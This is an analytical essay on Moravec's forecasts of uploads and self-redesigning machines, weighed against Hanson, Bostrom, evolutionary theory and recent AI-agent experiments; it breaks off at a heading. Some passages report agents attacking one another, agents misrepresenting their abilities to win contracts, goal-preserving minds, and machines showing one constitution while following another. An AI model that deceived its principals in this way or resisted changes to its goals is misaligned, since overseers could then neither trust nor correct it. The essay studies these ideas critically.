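An upload's original mental processes may disappear too gradually for anyone to notice. Suppose an upload replaces 1% of its remaining original processes every year. It will feel like the same person each morning, but after 500 years less than 1% of the original will be left. If it thinks a thousand times faster than a biological brain, it will experience those 500 years in six months. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished between the direct links that connect a person to who they were yesterday and the overlapping chain those links form over a lifetime. The upload's chain never breaks, but hardly any direct links connect its two ends. Whether the person has survived therefore depends on what they wanted to continue, since the chain is intact but most of their own loves and projects are gone.

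Moravec accepted this, writing in the same essay that long-term survival requires "change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors keep raising the standard. An immortal could hope only for "limited continuity over the short run". He concluded that it ultimately makes no difference whether machines carry on alone or with uploaded people, since competition would shape both into the same thing. This is hard to reconcile with the opening of the essay, where he recommends uploading as a way to avoid missing all the interesting developments, because by his own account an upload would see only the early ones.

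*Pigs in Cyberspace* describes another kind of afterlife for people. A vast mind might occasionally think about the human past in such detail that the people in it would be as alive as anyone else. Moravec argued that enough such minds would replay our entire history many times, so the present moment is "almost certainly" one of the replays. The replays would need a trivial amount of memory. But the argument works only if some of these minds want to spend time on us, and he had just said that human concerns would matter to them about as much as those of bacteria matter to us. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known simulation argument of 2003 leaves open the possibility that advanced civilisations run almost no such simulations.

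### Programs that have competed for memory

*Mind Children* gave present-day examples of information that spreads without anyone intending it. A reader's review on LibraryThing mentions a 1972 breakdown of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, when a chance error in a piece of data spread through the whole network. A well-documented failure of the same network in October 1980 shows how this can happen. Computers on the network passed along status messages and kept whichever version had the later serial number. The numbers ran to 63 and then started again, so the network compared them like hours on a clock face. Faulty hardware dropped bits from one message and produced three versions, numbered 8, 40 and 44. The network treated 40 as later than 8, 44 as later than 40, and 8 as later than 44. The versions therefore kept replacing one another, and the network was unusable for hours.

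The three messages did nothing useful and spread only because they fitted the copying rule better than correct messages did, but they could not improve. The biologist Thomas Ray counted a system as living only if it could both copy itself and evolve, which ruled out ordinary computer viruses. In 1990 he built Tierra, a system that could do both, in which small programs competed for processor time and memory.

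Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions that copied itself. Tierra sometimes flipped bits at random, and when memory filled up it deleted programs, generally the oldest first. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. In some runs, programs that could still copy themselves without help shrank to 22 instructions, which cut the processor steps needed to make a copy from 839 to 146.

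Tierra is the nearest thing to an experiment on the pressure Moravec described, and it partly supports him. Programs short of memory and time did shed code they could do without, but the result depended on how Ray divided processor time. When every program got equal time, short ones had the advantage because they finished copying sooner. When he gave programs time in proportion to their length, most of that advantage disappeared, and with a further adjustment he could favour long programs. Because none of the programs could think, the experiment doesn't show whether a mind can shed its feelings and still work well.

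The review also mentions cooperation, which *Mind Children* illustrates with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the same players meet many times. The strategy "tit for tat" cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. It won a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980. With the usual scores, two cooperators get 3 points each, two cheats get 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points. A player who always cheats earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. If the players meet only once, however, cheating earns more.

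According to the reviewer, Moravec concluded that robots would find it in their interests to cooperate with each other, "but not necessarily with us". Tit for tat works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the victim of a cheat can retaliate. Against a partner who can't retaliate, a cheat scores 5 points every round, and cooperating with a partner who has nothing to trade doesn't earn even the usual 3. An upload with a large body simulation and few useful skills could be unable to retaliate and also have nothing to trade.

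### Hanson's copied lawyers

In Moravec's cyberspace, people fall behind because AIs are cheaper to run. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson, who thanked Moravec for comments on a draft, asked what would happen without such AIs. He supposed that scientists learn to copy a brain, cell by cell, without understanding how the whole thing works, before anyone can write a program as capable as a person. Human minds would still be valuable, but anyone with enough hardware could copy them.

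Suppose, in Hanson's example, that contract lawyers earn 100 units a year, and one upload who does this work thinks life is worth living on 15, including the cost of her hardware. She can borrow the money for a copy, which can start work at once because it already knows the law. Both can then make more copies. If their number doubles every month, there will be over a million of them in 20 months. They have reason to continue until pay falls to about 15. A lawyer who insists on 40 will lose her job long before then, even though the total number of contract lawyers has grown.

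Biological people have so far escaped this because they multiply slowly. Bostrom (2009) put population growth at just over 1% a year and economic growth over the previous three decades at about 3%, so average income rose. A taste for large families could still spread by natural selection, but only over many generations. Hanson's example was the Hutterites, a North American religious group that had about nine children per family over a century. Selection among uploads can keep up with a changing economy because copies skip childhood and inherit their original's values almost exactly.

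Hanson expected this selection to favour capable people who "value life even when life is hard". Lenders would speed it up by looking for borrowers with the most extreme and pliable values. Uploads would lose interest in luxuries that did not make them more productive, and would seldom raise children, who cost more to train than a copy. They would also worry less about death, because a copy that ran out of money and lost its hardware would lose only its experiences since it split off. Some might regard this as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

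Robin Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because an upload with no leisure might work badly and one that copied itself recklessly would go broke. *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on the same scenario, also argues that simulating surroundings takes little computing power compared with running a brain. Uploads, which the book calls ems, could therefore spend their free time in comfortable virtual houses on a subsistence wage. This removes much of the reason for Moravec's first saving, which was to cut back the simulated body. If simulating a body takes little computing power and nobody sells better mental parts, an upload can keep its human mind and still compete.

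Hanson thought such lives would be worth living, since an upload would agree to make a copy only if she thought the copy would be glad to exist, and parents already give up some comfort to have children. This is reasonable as long as the choice really is hers. But Hanson also thought that pirates might steal a copy and torture millions of duplicates into working, and that if torture proved useful for changing values, somebody would probably use it. Even without such crimes, it is hard to know how much the approval of minds selected for approving should count. If a lender picks the one applicant in a million who likes working on 15 units, the others may still be right to refuse.

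Ordinary people would lose their wages but could still get rich if they owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads. Hanson wanted governments to tax copying if necessary and pay those who lost out. He opposed banning it because some country would go ahead anyway, and a delay would make the eventual change more sudden.

By 2026 AI systems could do much professional work, while nobody was close to simulating a human brain, which is not the order Hanson had assumed. He had written that cheap human-level AI would end the upload era, but it may now prevent that era from starting. His argument about copying applies at least as well to AI, since a company can train a model once and run any number of copies. His reassurance about the workers applies less well, because it depended on their being people.

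### Bostrom's uninhabited society

Bostrom's paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a process very like the one in *Pigs in Cyberspace* and treats it as a possible catastrophe. An upload could hire an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of knowing arithmetic itself. It could also hire a language module, and eventually an executive module to examine its goals and manage its affairs. Each module might be better than the part it replaces, yet the whole might no longer be conscious. Bostrom imagines a society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything today, but without any being whose welfare matters.

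The paper also considers a future in which the workers remain conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People like music, jokes, games and friendship partly because these once helped our ancestors to survive or find mates. Bostrom suggested that much human display is a hard-to-fake advertisement of ability. If an auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, such display would waste resources. Minds that went on dancing and telling jokes would grow more slowly in number than those that only worked. If the two groups started out equal, and the workers doubled every year while the dancers grew by 90%, after a century the dancers would be 0.6% as numerous as the workers.

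*Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, shows that he still held the main points ten years later. Artificial minds might lose consciousness if it did not help them earn wages, and good things that evolved in the past might not survive selection under new conditions. The guide also presents Hanson's view that people are too quick to feel distaste for a world of uploads. He compared them to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values, and thought they should study the children more carefully first. *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a Slate Star Codex blog essay, notes that Bostrom's crowded future of digital workers resembles Hanson's, though Hanson views it more favorably.

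Part of the disagreement is about facts. Hanson's workers are uploads of whole human brains that nobody understands well enough to take apart, so whatever makes people conscious is copied with the rest. Bostrom worried about what happens once someone can take them apart. Hanson did not deny that this would happen, and wrote that it would end the upload era and make the future much harder to predict. To some extent, then, he and Bostrom are describing earlier and later stages of the same future.

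More fundamentally, Moravec disagreed with Bostrom about consciousness. He agreed that the modules would replace the human mind, but he assumed that something conscious would remain. He wrote that even a chess program of 1992 had a consciousness, which was "pure chess". On that view, a society of streamlined programs would be full of experience, however strange. Few philosophers would agree that such a chess program was conscious. If Moravec was wrong about it, the wonderful bodiless minds in his essay might have no experience at all, like Bostrom's uninhabited society, and nothing in their behaviour would reveal the mistake.

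### Whether anyone could prevent it

*ems evolve* (2017), an essay on an investor's blog, argues that Bostrom's problem does not depend on the upload era lasting long. The essay grants that stranger minds would probably soon bring the era to an end, but holds that the problem requires only that power be spread out enough that a central government might be unable to enforce its rules. It uses X for whatever people want to preserve, such as consciousness or fun, since they will go on disagreeing about what that is.

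Whether competition removes a trait from digital minds depends on how the trait is connected to useful work. If any mind that plans and learns well is therefore conscious, competition will preserve consciousness without anyone having to protect it. If consciousness is a separate feature that uses even 1% of a mind's computing time, competition could still eliminate it. A line of minds that grows 1% faster in each generation will outnumber its rivals about 20,000 to one after a thousand generations, which takes 19 years with weekly copying. Nobody knows which possibility is true. Love of music seems easier than consciousness to separate from useful work, so it is probably in more danger.

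Bostrom thought that if competition threatened everything of value, persuading most minds to behave well would not be enough, because the few who refused would multiply. Someone would have to change the incentives, for example by taxing minds that had shed their feelings and subsidising those that had kept them, and the rules would have to apply everywhere. He argued that this could require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. Bostrom (2006) argued in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve, but acknowledged that it could be good, bad or neutral. An authority that controls which minds may copy themselves could restrict copying to its supporters.

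Hanson doubted that even a world government could stop people from copying minds in secret, so he preferred a tax. But minds copied in secret could also evade a tax, so enforcing one would require much of the same power as enforcing a ban. In Tierra, Ray could decide whether short or long programs won by changing one number, because he controlled the hardware every program ran on. A government that wanted to do the same for minds would need to control most of the hardware they could run on, and to gain that control before the minds that stood to lose by it had spread beyond its reach.

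## Whether selection still governs machines that redesign themselves

Taxes and police might restrain competition on Earth, but Moravec expected nobody to govern the Exes. He called Darwinian selection "the final arbiter" even though he expected Exes to rebuild themselves at will. In *The Age of Robots*, he wrote that they would spread "less by reproduction than reconstruction". No animal species could suddenly grow iron bones, but engineers replaced the vacuum tubes in radios with transistors and kept the same circuit design. An Ex could change its own body and mind in this way, planning each change and testing it on a prototype first.

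### Planning with limited foresight

His reason was that an Ex can't see far enough ahead. Its success depends largely on other Exes, which are as complicated as it is and are trying to predict its behaviour too. Prototypes reveal only the problems that appear quickly. Exes will therefore make mistakes, and one disastrous mistake or a long run of minor ones can destroy an Ex. Later generations will descend from the "lucky few" whose choices mostly turned out right.

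The economist Armen Alchian made much the same argument about companies in 1950. Managers who face an uncertain future can't know which plan will earn the most, but the companies whose plans happen to work survive in the market. Although most founders presumably have a plan, about half of new American businesses close within five years.

Planning doesn't rule out selection in principle either. Some definitions of natural selection require variation to be random, but *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) leaves that requirement out. Selection can act on deliberate changes, though it may then explain less of the result. Moravec's argument therefore depends on the machines making mistakes common and serious enough to determine which of them survive, and imperfect foresight alone doesn't guarantee that. An Ex that knows it can't predict its neighbours could hold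 large reserves, avoid irreversible changes and keep a backup of its earlier self on a distant comet. Exes that took these precautions might make many mistakes and still all survive.

Another difficulty is that "lucky" survivors can't pass on their luck. Suppose 1,024 Exes each face ten decisions that amount to calling a coin toss, and one wrong call is fatal. On average, one Ex survives. It will look wise, but its descendants will call the next toss correctly only half the time. This is why Godfrey-Smith requires that differences in a trait help cause differences in success. Selection can improve the Exes only if the survivors' good choices come from something they can pass on.

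### A changing design and a lasting constitution

Moravec described what Exes would pass on. He thought an Ex might divide its mind into a detailed design, which it changes often, and a "constitution" of general principles, which it hardly ever changes. He compared the two parts to a nation's laws and its constitution, or to a person's general knowledge and fundamental beliefs.

Moravec called constitutions "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world", and an Ex would deliberately leave its own unquestioned. It could calculate whether a new engine would work, but not what a habit of generosity or aggression would lead to over ten thousand years. Its best evidence for its principles would be that it had lived by them so far. Occasionally an Ex would alter its constitution by accident or after long study, or adopt part of another's, and the versions that worked better would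 slowly spread.

A year after *Robot* appeared, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall took up the idea in *Ethics for Machines* (2000) and suggested calling the constitution a conscience. He thought human morality had evolved in a similar way, as societies with useful rules prospered even when the rules went against their members' interests and common sense. In his view, moral codes are "smarter than the people" because they deal with long-term effects that nobody understood when the codes arose.

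DNA differs from a moral code, however, and selection requires only something that works like DNA. A constitution that required an Ex to honour agreements with strong neighbours and absorb weak ones might spread very well, though it would be a moral code only in the sense that it guides conduct.

Moravec's essay also contains two predictions about the law that seem to conflict. The companies' built-in laws would matter less and less in space, yet former companies would probably "retain much of corporate law". Both could come true if Exes kept the parts that help them deal with each other, such as contract rules, and let the human rights provisions lapse. He also expected former humans to remain decent, asking why anyone would choose to become a psychopath, but someone might if decency became a disadvantage.

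### Parents, copies and absorbed rivals

The best-known test for natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who listed three conditions in 1970:

1. Individuals differ in form, function or behaviour.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Lewontin's 1980 version requires inherited traits instead of inherited reproductive success. Godfrey-Smith explains that this is better because if tall parents have more children and height is inherited, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer helps anyone by then. His short definition is change in a population due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction.

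Exes would vary more than living things do, and constitutions could supply the inheritance, but reproduction is harder to account for. In an essay copied to a mailing list as *Moravec article available*, Moravec wrote that development can be seen as "incremental death and new birth". On that view, each redesigned version of an Ex is the child of the previous one. But if every parent has exactly one child, no line multiplies faster than any other, so selection begins only when some lines end, divide or grow faster than others.

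Growth also makes it hard to measure an Ex's success. An Ex that doubles in size is still one individual, but its constitution now controls twice as much matter. An Ex that splits in half has two offspring but no more matter than before. The Ex that split is more successful if success is measured by the number of individuals, but the Ex that grew is more successful if it is measured by the amount of matter.

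Botanists have argued for decades about whether a plant that sends up new stems from its roots is reproducing or only growing. A quaking aspen can look like a forest of thousands of trees, all growing from a single root system, and some biologists count it as one individual because its trunks are almost genetically identical. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, points out that by this rule a bacterium that divided without mutating would not have reproduced, although bacteria clearly evolve. He prefers a loose idea of reproduction that covers anything from a runner to a seed, as long as we know "who came from who" and roughly where one individual ends and another begins.

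The loose idea covers some of what Exes do better than the rest:

| What the Ex does | Nearest case in biology | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds itself and keeps its constitution | An oak growing | The same individual |
| Splits in two | A bacterium dividing | Two offspring and no surviving parent |
| Sends out a seed colony | A strawberry plant putting out a runner | One offspring and a surviving parent |
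| Writes its constitution into a neighbour's hardware | A prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal ones misfold | Somewhere between reproduction and alteration |
| Absorbs a neighbour and keeps part of its constitution | The cell that took in the ancestor of mitochondria | One individual with two ancestors |

An absorbed line can survive. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from bacteria that another cell took in between 2.2 and 1.5 billion years ago. They have lost most of their genes to the nucleus, but they still multiply on a partly independent schedule. An absorbed Ex might survive in the same way, as a component that keeps some of its old principles. If its owner keeps only the "useful thoughts", as Moravec put it, the Ex's line probably ends, though some of its knowledge remains.

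Counting by matter seems the more useful of the two methods, since matter is what Exes compete for. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) treats competition over reproduction as a core feature of the clearest cases of natural selection. Exes would resemble those cases more closely once no unclaimed matter remained and an Ex could grow only by taking matter from another.

### Surviving and multiplying

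Because Exes can live indefinitely, much of the selection among them would act through survival. Godfrey-Smith calls the simplest version "culling", as when a disease kills one type of individual faster than another and the mix of types changes without any reproduction. He regards this as at most a fragment of natural selection.

Suppose there are 500 careful Exes, each with a 99% chance of surviving each century, and 500 reckless ones, each with a 90% chance. After fifty centuries, about 303 careful Exes and 3 reckless ones are left. Selection has made the population 99% careful, but only by removing about two thirds of it, and it has not produced any new way of being careful.

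Philosophers of biology disagree about that limit. Zhang and Li (2025) note in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection* that most writers accept that survival alone can produce weak selection. The disagreement is about whether complex adaptations such as eyes can build up without parents and offspring. Zhang and Li think they can't, at least in biology.

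Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, thinks a population can evolve by natural selection without reproducing if it retains the effects of past selection and replaces the members it loses. New members need not have particular parents. He describes a model in which animals depend on microbes, and each new animal draws its microbes at random from a shared pool. Helpful microbes still become more common because the animals that carry them contribute more to the next generation.

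Papale's model fits one of Moravec's predictions well. Moravec expected minds to trade memories and traits until they became "transient individuals constituted from a communal pool". Nobody in such a society could trace who descended from whom, but popular fragments of minds would still spread. Selection would then act on the fragments and would not preserve any particular combination of them as a person.

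According to Papale, a population that never reproduces will most likely die out before its members accumulate many improvements. Exes could also avoid this fate, because each could accumulate improvements by rebuilding itself thousands of times. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that a mind seeking immortality must be ready "to adapt constantly from the inside". But these improvements would come from design, and selection would only remove the failures, which is a smaller role than it has in animals. Its role would grow if Exes divided and sent out colonies, which Moravec also expected them to do, though less often. Bourrat's *From survivors to replicators* used simple models to show that reproduction and heredity can themselves evolve in a population that starts without them.

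Simulated societies of AI agents hint that competing to survive and competing to reproduce lead to different behaviour. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14% of actions even under moderate pressure to survive. When every agent survived and they competed only to reproduce, attacks disappeared. However, no trait evolved in this experiment. The agents responded to their situation using what the underlying language model had learned from human writing, which may include the idea that one doesn't attack a potential mate.

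How agents behave also depends on the model they run on. In an experiment from *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents could reproduce, share energy and attack one another, but only those running on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were aggressive. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini reproduced often, shared little and stopped moving around once they had plenty of energy. If the first Exes differed as much as these models, the same environment could make some of them fight and others settle down.

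### What the Price equation separates

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that divides any change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything that alters a trait between ancestor and descendant. For Exes, that second part is mostly redesign. If z is a trait and w is fitness divided by the population's average fitness, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

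The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how strongly having more of the trait is associated with leaving more descendants. The other term is the average change in the trait from ancestor to descendant, weighted toward ancestors that leave more descendants.

Suppose half the Exes cooperate (trait 1, fitness 1.1) and half don't (trait 0, fitness 0.9). The average trait is 0.5. Each cooperator also rewrites itself to be less cooperative, which lowers its trait by 0.1.

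- **Selection:** cooperators' descendants make up 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 of the next population, which adds 0.05 to the average.
- **Rewriting:** that 55% of the population drops by 0.1, which takes away 0.055.
- **Total:** the average falls by 0.005, from 0.5 to 0.495.

The cooperators won the competition, but cooperation still declined. A rewrite that lowered the trait by about 0.09 would have cancelled the effect of selection. If each rewrite removed a tenth of what remained, the trait in a line of cooperators would fall to 0.12 after 20 rewrites, and the line would lose almost all of any advantage it owed to cooperating.

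There is some reason to expect rewriting to go in this direction. Hall thought that people who tinker with their own moral codes begin by making them fit their self-interest better. An Ex could do the same at every redesign, whereas animals can't alter their genes this way.

Moravec could reasonably reply that when an Ex rewrites itself badly and fails, its bad rewriting disappears with it. Frank (2011) points out in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that a parent that reproduces little also adds little to the rewriting term. Selection could therefore favour Exes that protect their principles from constant revision, which is the purpose of a constitution. But this works only if Exes fail often enough. An Ex that redesigns itself every day and faces a serious threat once in a thousand years goes through about 365,000 redesigns between threats.

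Mergers make the division between selection and rewriting less clear. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) explains that in Price's method a descendant can have several ancestors, each of which gets a fraction of the credit. Suppose a cooperative Ex with a trait of 1 and an uncooperative one with a trait of 0 merge into a single Ex with a trait of 0.8, which raises the average by 0.3. If they contributed equal amounts of matter and each gets half the credit, rewriting accounts for the whole increase. If credit follows the share of the constitution that each supplied, 0.8 and 0.2, selection accounts for all of it. Because the same merger can be counted either way, whether selection is the final arbiter among Exes that merge often is partly a matter of definition.

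Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield have criticised the equation as a tautology, quoting a comparison with the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is true by definition but thinks it is useful because it separates selection from other causes. The equation can't show that Moravec was right, since any outcome would fit it, but it shows what someone would have to measure to test his claim.

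### Selection among arithmetic agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that comes close to measuring whether selection still governs machines that redesign themselves. They deliberately built a small market that met Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Dan Hendrycks and others have warned that AI systems will come to meet these conditions on their own.

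Each population had 20 agents running on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged them 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote.

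When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" to create a replacement. In a neutral condition without money, they removed two agents at random each round and rewrote the prompts of randomly chosen parents. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with surviving descendants (of 20) |
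|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The agents never learned the rules of their market, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have planned these changes. The experiment therefore tests an extreme version of Moravec's premise, in which minds foresee nothing. Under these conditions, selection on a short inherited text was enough to transform the population. The experiment doesn't show how much selection would achieve among minds that can plan.

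The neutral condition gives some indication of how strong the rewriting term is. Accuracy rose by 29 points there without any selection, about half the rise in the market with fines. The rise could be chance, since it was not statistically significant over ten runs. Rewriting also had more opportunities to act in the neutral condition, which replaced two agents a round, compared with 0.74 in the market with fines. But if the model does tend to make prompts more careful, selection easily overcame that tendency in the market that charged for tokens.

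That market gives reason to doubt that decency would survive selection. Careful work uses more tokens, and accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents. Selection for answers that used few tokens therefore removed correct ones, even though accuracy itself carried no penalty. Any principle that puts an Ex at a disadvantage, and that none of its partners rewards, could disappear in the same way.

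### Whether reputation would keep Exes decent

Moravec thought partners would reward decency, because Exes would remember how billions of others had behaved and could avoid those that cheated. A person, by comparison, can maintain only about two hundred relationships.

Research on cooperation supports part of this. Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund showed in 1998 that individuals can benefit from helping strangers who will never return the favour, provided that others find out and help them in turn. In their model, the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation must be greater than the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the helper loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 5, that chance must exceed 20%. Exes with good memories and fast communications should easily meet this condition.

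But a reputation is useful only if the mind that earned it still exists. If an Ex rewrites itself overnight, its record describes its predecessor. Moravec's constitution would help, because partners could favour Exes that never change their principles. They would need a way to inspect those principles, though, or an Ex could display one constitution and follow another. It could also escape a bad record by splitting off a new Ex, much as the owner of a failed company starts again under another name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when traders can freely take new identities, they have good reason to distrust all newcomers, which in space would include honest emigrants from Earth.

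Cooperation also depends on the chance of meeting again. With the usual scores in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat is secure against cheats only if each round has at least a two-thirds chance of being followed by another. If both players know which round is the last, they have a reason to cheat in it, then in the round before, and so on back to the start. Immortals who never know which meeting will be their last avoid this problem, which supports Moravec's argument.

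Absorption brings the problem back, because an Ex that absorbs its partner knows they will not meet again. Suppose an Ex could gain 3 units a year by trading with a small neighbour, or 4 a year by absorbing it and using its matter. Absorption would yield more however long both of them might live, unless other Exes punished it. Large Exes might not bother to punish it, because they would mainly want to know how another Ex treats its equals. An emigrant who negotiated terms in advance, as Moravec suggested, might get better ones if several Exes were bidding, but would still end up inside one of them.

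Experiments with AI agents give mixed results on whether competition makes them more cooperative. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents repeatedly played a game of giving to one another. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Because the study had no neutral condition, Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the changes came from how agents rewrote strategies rather than from selection.

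Two other studies they describe are less encouraging. Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts, reflect on the results and rewrite their own instructions. This is closer to Moravec's reconstruction than the arithmetic market was, since each agent redesigned itself and nobody bred new agents from the winners. The agents learned to win more contracts by misrepresenting their abilities. El and Zou (2025) found that models trained to compete for an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully. Both results suggest that competing for approval rewards a mind for seeming trustworthy, which requires it to be trustworthy only if others can check.

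### Few minds, one mind and exact copies

Selection has little effect if there are only a few Exes. Suppose there are ten, of which five are decent and have a 98% chance of surviving each century, while the others have a 96% chance. In about three centuries out of four, none dies, and when one does, it may well be a decent one. With 10,000 Exes, about 300 die each century, and the decent ones' advantage shows up much more reliably. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when an advantage is smaller than one divided by the size of the population. The arithmetic market had only 20 agents, but the advantages were very large. An agent that wrote 310 tokens an answer lost 210 units a round and was bankrupt after five rounds. Moravec could accept this objection and reply that it doesn't apply to his forecast, because he expected a rich ecology of Exes. But he also expected large Exes to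 absorb small ones, which would reduce their number unless they divided often enough.

If absorption continued until one Ex controlled everything, selection between Exes would stop. It would also stop under the singleton that Bostrom proposed as a remedy for harmful competition. With only one individual, the covariance in Price's equation is zero, and any further change comes from rewriting. Hall thought that once a human culture is dominant, selection no longer removes bad variations in its moral code, and they build up until they undermine it. He gave Rome and dynastic China as examples.

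Selection could also continue inside the dominant Ex. Godfrey-Smith estimates that human cells pick up about 1.8 small mutations each time they divide, so two cells whose common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago differ in about 144 places. Most of these differences are harmless, but some let a line of cells multiply at the body's expense, which is how cancer develops. Messages between the parts of an Ex spread across the solar system would take hours, even at the speed of light. If the parts redesigned themselves between messages, they could become rivals or parasites.

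Digital minds might prevent such drift by copying their principles exactly. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a mind will usually try to protect its goals from change, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the current ones. Error-correcting codes can already keep a file intact for as long as someone maintains the hardware. But the meaning of a text can change even when its words don't. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, yet the Supreme Court decided only in 2005 that the ban covers executing people for crimes they committed as minors. An Ex that had replaced all its concepts many times would have had to reinterpret its constitution each time.

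Selection might also fail to favor some goals over others. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, argued in 2012 that space colonists who wanted to create happy lives could spread almost as fast as colonists who only wanted to spread, since they could postpone creating those lives until the competition for space was over. Exes that are patient and understand that they must survive first would behave alike while they compete, even if their aims were very different. Selection would then remove impatient and careless minds but leave the others' final aims much as they were.

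Exact copying would make selection more effective as long as Exes still had different constitutions, because rewriting could no longer undo the winners' advantage. But if all the first Exes had the same constitution and copied it perfectly, there would be no variation in it to select. The outcome would then depend largely on whoever wrote the first version. Hall thought that selection left to itself would eventually produce machines with a conscience, but only after many societies of AIs had destroyed themselves through fighting. He didn't want to wait for that, and wanted people to build the conscience in from the start.

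## The argument for accepting replacement by machines

Moravec could be right about this competition without giving anyone a reason to welcome the outcome, since selection also favours harmful things such as plagues. He argues separately for welcoming it, in just a few paragraphs written between 1978 and 1999 and in some answers to interviewers.

### "Bow out"

The best-known version of the argument is a passage in *Robot* that Moravec also used in his synopsis of the book. He predicts that robots will push people out of essential roles and could rather quickly "displace us from existence". He is "not as alarmed as many" because he considers the machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". In his view, they are humanity's best hope for a long-term future, as earlier generations of children were, so people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

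"Displace us from existence" means extinction, so Moravec was consoling people for more than the loss of their jobs. The only reason he gives for staying calm is that the machines are our descendants. If they are not, all that remains is his prediction that robots may wipe out humanity and his recommendation to help them.

The closing advice to bow out is also odd, because bowing out is voluntary and people who lose their place to a stronger competitor have no choice. The advice also makes usefulness the condition for staying. Moravec told Platt that by around 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people, so on a strict reading people should start leaving then. He can't have meant it that strictly, because in the next paragraph of the synopsis he promises "a comfortable retirement before we fade away", and retired people contribute little by definition.

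Moravec had written in this tone since the 1980s. The prologue to *Mind Children* describes people as "aged parents" who "silently fade away" after their offspring leave to seek their fortunes. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) connects him with technology executives who hold similar views today, and quotes a 1987 text in which Moravec looked forward to machine descendants "in whom we can take pride".

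### From personal death to "long term suicide"

The reasoning goes back to Moravec's 1978 essay. Biology has committed each of us to death anyway, he argued, and whatever immortality we can hope for lies in our children and our culture. We should therefore be happy to see that culture become as capable as possible. Trying to hobble its growth would be "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide", because the universe is "one random event after another". Sooner or later an unstoppable virus will evolve, or an asteroid will hit the Earth, or the Sun will explode, or invaders will arrive from a culture that never slowed its own evolution. (The Sun is the wrong kind of star to explode, but it will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years.)

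The meaning of "we" changes during the argument. Most people who accept that they will die would be horrified if humanity died too. A woman of 80 may be at peace with her own death and still care very much whether her town survives her. The claim that slowing the machines down is suicidal depends on the same change in meaning. If machines replace people, the people are gone, just as if an asteroid had killed them. Slowing the machines down is suicidal only if "we" means human culture, whether people or machines carry it on.

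Moravec never set out the whole argument in order, but his essays, books and interviews add up to something like this:

1. Intelligent machines will descend from us, through culture instead of genes.
2. They will carry on much of what we value.
3. Good parents accept that their children will surpass and outlive them.
4. Machines can survive disasters that biological people can't.
5. The change is close to inevitable.

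He concludes that people should help the machines along and accept their own replacement.

### Children by culture

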